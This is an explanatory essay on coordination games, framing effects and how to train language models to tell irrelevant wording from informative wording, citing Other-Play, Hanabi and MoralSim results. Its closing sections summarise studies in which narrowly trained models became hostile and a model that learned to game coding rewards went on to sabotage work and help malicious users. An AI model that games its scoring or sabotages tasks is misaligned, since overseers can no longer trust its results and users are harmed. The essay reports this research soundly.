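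Other-Play instead looks for the policy that does best with a relabeled version of itself. It maximizes

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where *J* is the expected score of the pair, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. Suppose each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise one of the nine. Because the relabeling shuffles those nine, the expected score is

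0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

The expected payoff is 0.11 if the players never choose the 0.9 lever (*q* = 0) and reaches its maximum of 0.9 if they always choose it (*q* = 1). The best choice is therefore the lever with the lowest payoff, the only one both players can identify without labels. In the experiment, agents trained with Other-Play scored 0.9 both in training and with new partners, while self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with new partners.

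Even this solution depends on the partner. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent that expects to meet ordinary self-play agents should pick at random among the 1-point levers, because it would never match those agents on the 0.9 lever.

People may not find the 0.9 lever obvious either. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with two interchangeable equilibria and a third that was best for the pair as a team. People were less likely to reason about what was best for the pair when both players would earn more in either of the other equilibria, a disadvantage the 0.9 lever shares.

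### Conventions in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints about color or rank. The team tries to play the cards of each color in order, and each mistake loses one of its three lives.

Self-play agents can give a hint a secret meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Hu and colleagues trained an agent that used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another of their training runs took it to mean "play your second card".

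The five colors are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). Other-Play draws from these relabelings during training. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, a strong self-play method, and to a version of SAD that also learns to predict whether a card is playable. They trained 12 agents with each method. The table gives average scores.

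| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely changed scores with the training partner but greatly improved scores with other agents. A color is a poor focal point in Hanabi, because nothing makes "blue" the natural signal for the first card. Players lose little by giving up such conventions when they can also use hints literally.

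The benefit extended to games with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The sample is small and Hu and colleagues call the result preliminary, but the difference is large.

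Other-Play removes a convention only if the relabelings it is given would break it. One of the trained agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colors leaves that convention intact, because it doesn't matter which color the hint names. Similarly, if a trainer randomizes the names of actions but not their order, models can still coordinate on the first option.

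Later methods need less information about a game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained a sequence of agents, each to play well with the one below it, and obtained competitive results without supplying the symmetries. The key change was training all the agents at the same time. Hu and colleagues had tried similar ideas without success, and they note that these fail in the lever game. With a partner who pulls levers at random, a 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so the second agent in the sequence wrongly picks a 1-point lever.

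*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play to transformations that go beyond relabeling but still roughly preserve the expected score. Applying 11 learned transformations to trained Hanabi agents lowered their average score only from 23.59 to 23.34.

### When several conventions remain

Removing the labels can leave more than one best way to play. Treutlein and colleagues define the label-free coordination problem, in which designers agree on a training algorithm but each work with a randomly relabeled copy of the game. Each designer trains a full team and then contributes one agent to a mixed team. Treutlein and colleagues show that Other-Play can fail at this problem.

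In one example, two agents choose between two levers twice, gaining 1 point for each match and losing 1 for each mismatch. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. Without labels, they have an even chance of matching in the first round, so they earn 0 points on average. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either convention earns 1 point in the second round. If they don't match, they again have an even chance of matching in the second round and earn 0 points on average. Either convention therefore earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 points on average over the two rounds.

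But if one agent repeats and the other switches, then whenever they match in the first round they lose the second, and their average score is −0.5. Other-Play learned the two conventions about equally often, so agents from different runs would average about zero.

Treutlein and colleagues solve the formal problem with a tie-breaking rule. The rule assigns every candidate policy a number that doesn't depend on labels, and each designer submits the policy with the highest number. In two small games, agents chosen this way came close to the best possible score. Treutlein and colleagues still consider the solution unsatisfactory. The numbers can come from a randomly initialized neural network that all the designers must share, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement the problem was meant to exclude.

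A shared preference for simple behavior might justify repeating a successful choice. Treutlein and colleagues therefore suggest that designers share only high-level ideas, although they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Language models from different companies would face the same difficulty in repeated games, because even if each ignored labels perfectly, one might repeat its choice after a match and another might switch.

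### Shared framings can reward the use of labels

Randomizing the framing does not stop a model from learning to use it if the model trains with a copy of itself and both copies read the same prompt. Suppose the trainer redraws the names and order of two interchangeable options for every game. A model that always picks the option listed first wins every game, because its copy picks the same one. A payoff-invariant model wins only half. Writing π(*a* | *f*) for the probability of option *a* in framing *f*, the average reward is

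*J*(π) = Σ_f *P*(*f*) Σ_a π(*a* | *f*)².

The inner sum is highest when the model always makes the same choice in a given framing, whatever that choice is, so training rewards the dependence on wording that the trainer wanted to remove.

Other-Play gives each player a separate relabeling, which Hu and colleagues describe as an asymmetric kind of domain randomization. If each copy sees its own random names and order, two copies that both pick the first option, or both pick the one named "A", match only half the time. So does every other policy, since the names and order no longer help either copy predict the other's choice. Separate framings remove the reward for using labels, but they don't reward choosing evenly, so an old preference for "A" can remain.

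Stories can have a similar effect in a Stag Hunt. Suppose two hunters each get 3 if they hunt the stag together, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 1. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*, hunting the stag yields 3*p* on average, so it is better when *p* is above 1/3.

A model might begin training by hunting the stag 60 per cent of the time in a story about friends and 20 per cent of the time in a story about rivals. When two copies of the model play each other and read the same story, hunting the stag earns 1.8 on average among friends and 0.6 among rivals. Training therefore pushes the model toward the stag in the story about friends and toward hares in the story about rivals, although the payoffs are the same. Once the model has settled into this pattern, neither copy can gain by changing only its own choice.

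If each copy instead gets one of the two stories by a separate coin toss, its partner hunts the stag 40 per cent of the time on average, whichever story the copy reads. Hunting the stag then earns 1.2 in both stories, and training favors it in both. Separate draws work well for names, order and format but are awkward for stories, because one player may read that the two are friends while the other reads that they are rivals. An opponent program that ignores the story avoids this contradiction.

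### When a label is evidence about the other player

Outside training, a game's story may reveal something about how a real partner will play. Suppose a hunter in the same Stag Hunt thinks her partner will hunt the stag with probability 0.2 after a neutral description and 0.6 after a friendly one. If both beliefs are accurate and the two descriptions are equally common, the average payoffs are as follows.

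| | Neutral description | Friendly description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunt hares | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always hunt the stag | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Hunt the stag only after the friendly description | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The hunter who responds to the story does best, and she does so by caring only about her own payoffs. A payoff-invariant policy can earn at most 1.2 here.

The same change in belief gives her no reason to cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because defecting earns her more points whatever the other player does. The advantage of defecting grows from 1.2 to 1.6 points as the probability that the other player cooperates rises from 0.2 to 0.6. So if GPT-4 was pursuing only the stated payoffs, greater trust in a friend can't explain why it went from never cooperating to almost always cooperating in Lorè and Heydari's experiment.

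Many people do care about more than the stated payoffs. Suppose a player dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner as much as losing 4 points. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 4 = 1 to her, and her other payoffs stay at 3, 0 and 1. These are the payoffs of the Stag Hunt above, so she should cooperate whenever she thinks the probability that her partner will cooperate is above 1/3. A label that changes only her beliefs about what her partner will do can now change her choice.

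Experiments with people give this explanation some support. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reports that several studies have found more cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma called the "Community Game" than in one called the "Wall Street Game" or "Stock Market Game". Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) found this with American college students and with Israeli pilots and their instructors, in games of several rounds. The name mattered far more than people asked to predict the results had expected, and the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. The name also seemed to change what players expected of each other.

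Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tried to separate beliefs from preferences. If the word "Community" simply made people want to cooperate, it should still work when only one of the two players controls her own action. But the difference between the names disappeared in that case, and also when the players moved one after the other, with the second seeing the first's choice. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that social labels help players coordinate their expectations and do not directly create a desire to cooperate.

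In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023) measured people's social preferences separately from their beliefs about others in public goods games. Framing had mixed effects, and both preferences and beliefs helped predict how much people gave.

The effect can also reverse. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players gave more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community". The difference disappeared after controlling for the players' beliefs, which again suggests that the name worked through expectations. The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reports two studies in which giving was lowest when the game was called "Community" and the players were called first and second movers rather than leaders and followers. The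 players who moved first gave less, and the others followed their example.

A model has to estimate how its particular partner will respond to a label such as "community", rather than assume that the label always means cooperation. A partner that has learned to ignore framing will play the same way whatever the label.

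## Which differences in wording should a model still respond to?

A trainer who randomizes wording has to separate nuisance framings from informative ones. A nuisance framing changes nothing that a player should take into account, as when an action's name changes from "J" to "F". An informative framing is evidence about payoffs, other players, norms or permissions. For example, a friendly story can be evidence about how a partner will play, and wording can also carry information about laws, promises, harm to outsiders and what a user has authorized. Where to draw the line depends partly on an old dispute about whether people can ever be justified in deciding differently when the same facts are described in two ways.

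### The case for ignoring the description

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman describe a principle of invariance, which holds that changing how a choice is described should not change what people choose if the outcomes stay the same. They cite a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. More people favored radiation when the statistics were given as deaths than when the same statistics were given as survivors, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

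Such inconsistency can cost money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73 per cent took the sure gain and gambled to avoid the sure loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent made the opposite choices, which give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, and so are $10 better either way. When the options appeared already combined, everyone chose the better combination.

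Lorè and Heydari apply a similar standard to language models. They write that a rational player would only ever play a dominant action, and when a model plays the same game differently in different settings, they take it as a sign that the model is susceptible to framing. By that standard, GPT-4's cooperation with a friend in the Prisoner's Dilemma was a mistake.

### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

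The main objection is that speakers choose their descriptions for reasons. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning each is true whenever the other is, without being information equivalent.

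Sher and McKenzie recount one of their experiments in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted the dice. When black and white each came up three times, 83 per cent of participants reported the number of blacks if black was the rare color on their die, but only 36 per cent if it was the common color.

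A listener can learn from the speaker's choice of description. Suppose she knows that the result was three of each color, and that black was equally likely to be the rare or the common color. If the speaker reports "three blacks", the probability that black was rare rises from 50 per cent to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 per cent. The same reasoning works for any fact that makes a speaker more likely to choose one description.

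Sometimes the wording conveys the speaker's opinion. An earlier study had found that people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked other people to describe a team's record to a manager. Those who had read about an outstanding team were more likely to report its successes than those who had read about a terrible team with the same record. A manager who responds to the wording is therefore responding to an implied recommendation.

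McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, acknowledge that nobody has established this defense for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. They also point out that an experimenter who assigns descriptions at random makes them uninformative. Framing randomization likewise makes every story in training uninformative. A model may correctly learn that the story reveals nothing in training, and then treat a user's wording as uninformative even when the user chose it for a reason.

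McKenzie and colleagues' second objection is that invariance assumes complete preferences. If a person has no settled ranking of two options, choosing one under one description and the other under another need not be an error. Suppose a user in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 values the other player's payoff at somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8 of her own, but hasn't decided exactly where. Against a cooperating player, defecting is worth 5 to her and cooperating is worth between 4.5 and 5.4, so a model acting for her could make either choice without going against her values.

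Values can also conflict. Bermúdez argues in *Against extensionality* (2022) that some framing effects, but not all, are rational. According to McKenzie and colleagues, he thinks a rational person facing a conflict of values should be able to see the problem from several perspectives, each with its own framing. They add that the theory of how to choose in such conflicts is far from settled, and that anyone who defends framing effects as rational has to make the case for each one separately.

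The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tversky and Kahneman apply their principle to descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, regard as the same problem. A person may well decide on reflection that a deal with a friend and a deal with a stranger are different problems, but is unlikely to say that about "J" and "F".

### A test with four questions

A practical test asks what a reader could learn from a change in wording:

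1. Does it bear on payoffs that the numbers leave out, including harm to people outside the game?
2. Does it bear on who the other player is or how that player will act?
3. Does it bear on what the law or a shared norm requires?
4. Does it bear on what the user has authorized the model to do?

If the answer to all four questions is no, the change is a nuisance framing and the model's choice should stay the same. If any answer is yes, the change is informative and the model should take it into account, although the best action may still be the same. The table applies the test to six changes.

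| Change in wording | What it can reveal | Should the choice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions "A" and "B" become "J" and "F" | nothing | no |
| The rows of the payoff table change places | nothing | no |
| Payoffs in "dollars" become payoffs in "crowns" | perhaps the size of the stakes | usually not |
| The other player is a friend | the friend's likely choice, and perhaps unstated payoffs | depends on the game |
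| A price agreement is described as collusion | illegality, and harm to customers | yes, if it had seemed acceptable |
| One action breaks a contract | a legal duty, unstated costs and limits on authority | usually yes |

The first two are clear unless the players have to coordinate. In a game with interchangeable options, a name or position that both players can see may be their only way to choose the same one.

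A model should ignore the currency's name if the amounts are worth the same or the currency is invented. But 5 dollars is worth much more than 5 yen, and a cautious player in a Stag Hunt may reasonably take more risk with the yen. A real currency can also suggest which country the players are in, and therefore which laws apply.

Whether a model should respond to the word "friend" depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, the word can change the best choice by making the partner seem more trustworthy. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, it changes the best choice only if the payoffs don't include something the user cares about, such as the friendship itself.

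A price agreement between sellers shows why moral language shouldn't simply make a model more cooperative. Suppose two sellers in a Prisoner's Dilemma have agreed to charge a high price. "Cooperating" means keeping to the agreement, and each seller earns 3 if both do so and 1 if both undercut. If customers lose 4 for every seller who keeps the price high, the total for everyone is 6 − 8 = −2 when both keep it and 2 when both undercut. This reversal doesn't appear in the payoff table, which lists only the sellers. The harm would be just as great if the prompt called the agreement "industry harmony", so a model should respond to the facts described and treat the word "collusion" as further evidence.

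In the contract example, the model should usually cooperate, even when breaking the contract pays more. The right choice is less clear if the payoffs already include compensation for the other party, since some businesses consider it legitimate to break a contract and pay for the breach. The user should make that decision, and a model without clear authority should ask before acting.

The test is weakest when the speaker has an interest in the outcome. A negotiator may call any refusal to lower a price a "betrayal", and the word is then evidence of the negotiator's attitude or tactics, not of a broken promise. It helps to check whether the rest of the prompt describes something that could be betrayed, such as a promise. If "betray" is just the conventional name for defecting in a laboratory game, it is a nuisance framing. The test also doesn't determine how much weight a model should give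 to an informative framing, because that depends on the user's values and on the law.

### How models respond to moral stakes

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) measures how far moral stakes change a model's play. Its test, MoralSim, uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a repeated public goods game. Each game has a neutral version and three moral ones. In the first moral version, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, two rival AI companies can protect or violate their users' privacy. In the third, two makers of a household cleaner can choose a safe process or a cheaper one that harms the environment.

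In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two rival companies compete for new users. In a month that would otherwise bring 100, each gets 50 if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, watchdogs notice and the total falls to 60, or 30 each. Violating privacy is therefore the dominant action in a single round.

Backmann and colleagues tested nine models against an opponent that always cooperated and, in separate setups, one that always defected. In half of the setups, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. There were 32 setups, covering two games, four versions of each, two opponents, and the presence or absence of this threat. The researchers ran each setup with five random seeds and gave the models no explicit goal. The table shows average cooperation in per cent. In the public goods game, this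 is the share of its money that a model paid into the common fund.

| | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

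Every model cooperated more when the stakes were moral, by between 8 and 48 percentage points. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased the prompts in two of the setups for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation differed from the original by an average of only 1.8 points. GPT-4o, at least, responded roughly as a designer would want, a little to paraphrase and a lot to moral stakes. But the paraphrase test was small, and it didn't rename actions or change the story.

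Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to playing by the payoffs in every version, which meant violating privacy, polluting and misreporting earnings most of the time. Qwen3 235B would rank first if models were scored only on insensitivity to framing, because its cooperation changed least between the neutral and moral versions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may behave differently.

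Most of the models cooperated most in the contract version, where only the business partner suffers, and least in the privacy version, where the users do, so they were not mainly responding to harm to outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the players are partners in the contract version and competitors in the other two. All nine models also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game.

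A designer can check whether a model is drawing an inference from a word or just reacting to its associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same two explanations for why people prefer beef labeled "75% lean" to beef labeled "25% fat". "Lean" may simply sound better, or it may suggest that most beef is fattier. One way to tell these explanations apart is to supply the fact that people would otherwise have to infer. In a study that McKenzie and colleagues describe, people rated a basketball player more highly when told that he made 40% of his shots than when told that he missed 60%. The effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well, and so presumably knew what percentage is typical.

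The equivalent for a Stag Hunt is to state the probability that the partner will hunt the stag and to say that the payoffs include everything the players care about. If the word "friend" still changes the model's choice, the model isn't using the word as evidence about the partner.

### Training on both kinds of pairs

A designer can teach the model this distinction by building pairs of prompts around the same payoff table. In a nuisance pair, the wording differs but corresponding actions earn the same reward. An informative pair has different rewards because one prompt contains a fact that should change the choice.

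Suppose the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates half the time, so defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 1.5. The designer deducts 4 points for breaking a contract that the user wants to keep, or for taking part in an illegal price agreement. The last row of the table uses a different game, in which cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1.5.

| Prompt | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
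|---|---|---|
| Neutral story, actions "J" and "F" | 1.5 | 3 |
| The same story with the names swapped | 1.5 | 3 |
| Defecting breaks a contract | 1.5 | −1 |
| A contract exists but permits both actions | 1.5 | 3 |
| Cooperating keeps an illegal price agreement | −1 | 1.5 |

The first two rows form a nuisance pair, and the first and third form an informative pair. Without the fourth row, a model could get the full reward by cooperating whenever the word "contract" appears. The fifth row prevents a similar shortcut, cooperating whenever a prompt mentions a legal or moral issue. Each prompt should also appear with many names, orders and formats, so that the only reliable difference between the prompts is the fact itself.

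The deduction has to exceed 1.5 points to change the best action in the third row. Above that, its size makes no difference to GRPO in this game, because there are only two possible rewards and GRPO rescales them to the same advantages whether the deduction is 2 points or 20. The model therefore learns a flat rule against breaking the contract. To teach it to weigh a minor breach against a large gain, a designer has to include training games in which the gain is larger than the deduction.

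A model can learn to respond to a friendly partner without any deduction from its payoffs. In a Stag Hunt, the opponent program could hunt the stag often enough in friendly stories to make the stag the better choice, but not often enough in neutral ones. The ordinary payoffs would then teach the model to respond to the story. This deliberately breaks the condition that the opponent's play doesn't depend on the framing. The opponent's rates of hunting the stag should come from data on real partners, or the model will learn a stereotype the designer invented.

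A consistency penalty belongs only on the nuisance pairs. The test results should stay separate too:

nuisance score = average of |π(defect | *x*) − π(defect | *x*′)| over nuisance pairs

informative score = share of informative pairs in which the model takes the better action in both prompts

The model's choice should change in almost none of the nuisance pairs, where the difference in wording is irrelevant, and in almost all of the informative pairs, where it matters. The designer should report these two rates separately, because a combined score could hide a serious fault. If a test had 900 nuisance pairs and 100 informative ones, a model that played perfectly by the payoff table and ignored everything else would pass 90 per cent of the pairs, but it would break every contract whenever doing so gave it a higher payoff. The designer should also report the informative pairs that call for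 more cooperation separately from those that call for less.

### The danger of too much invariance

Image recognition has had a version of this problem. Researchers had worried mainly about networks that changed their answer when someone altered an image in ways that people could hardly see. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that networks can also ignore changes that matter. They could change an image from one handwritten digit to another, for example, without changing the network's internal activations.

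In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that training a network to ignore unimportant changes can make it more likely to ignore important ones. They studied networks trained to give the same answer whenever an image changed by less than a set amount, so the size of a change served as the measure of its importance. Some changes within that limit made human judges see a different digit, but the networks kept their old answer.

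That assumption is even less safe for text. Adding "without the client's permission" or deleting "not" is a small edit to a long prompt, but it can change which choice is right. A trainer who generates paraphrases automatically and rewards the model for making the same choice in each could easily include such an edit by mistake.

The reward lost by ignoring a difference in wording depends on how often the informative prompt appears. Suppose training has left a model unable to distinguish the neutral prompt in the table from the one in which defecting breaks a contract. If a fraction *q* of the prompts are neutral, defecting earns 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 on average, and cooperating earns 1.5. Defecting is better whenever *q* is above 0.625. With 80 per cent neutral prompts, the model would earn the most by always defecting, even when that breaks a contract. Its average reward would be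 2.2, compared with 2.7 for a model that could tell the prompts apart, so the training curve might look acceptable.

### Rewarding a model for choosing "betray"

Loaded names are useful in training because models react to them. But a trainer who includes "betray" will sometimes reward the model for choosing it. If the names are random, "betray" is the better action only half the time, so the model learns to ignore the word when choosing, rather than to prefer betrayal. The model could then wrongly apply this lesson to prompts in which someone really would be betrayed.

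Work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, gives some reason for concern. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant's behavior.

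Reinforcement learning can have similar side effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks after teaching it ways to cheat the scoring. The model learned to cheat and also became willing to sabotage other work and cooperate with malicious users. After further safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. A trainer who checks a game-playing model only by asking it moral questions could miss the same kind of problem.

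One remedy that worked was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that the unwanted behavior is acceptable or expected. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish and the instruction was later removed, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

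In framing randomization, the trainer wants the model to carry its attention to payoffs beyond training, but not its indifference to moral words. Training with an instruction such as "choose by the payoffs" might produce a model that follows the payoffs only when told to. A better instruction would explain only the names: "The action names were assigned at random and do not describe what the actions do." The trainer should leave this sentence out of some tests with neutral names, to see whether the model still plays by the payoffs.

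All of this evidence is indirect, because insecure code and cheating are bad behavior in themselves, whereas choosing an action arbitrarily named "betray" in a practice game harms nobody. The closest results from games are mixed. The small models that Tennant and colleagues rewarded only for their own points leaned toward defecting in a story about flatmates with no stated payoffs. In *Pedagogical Games*, however, moral rewards in purely numerical games reduced harmful actions elsewhere. Both studies consistently rewarded one kind of behavior, which training with random names would not do.

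A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same payoff tables, one with neutral names and the other with names such as "betray" and "keep faith", assigned at random. Both would then face situations with real promises, contracts and possible victims, including tasks where the model has to act as well as answer questions. If the second copy broke more promises than the first, the loaded names would be the likely cause. A third copy, trained with the loaded names and the sentence explaining them, would show whether the explanation prevents the extra broken promises.
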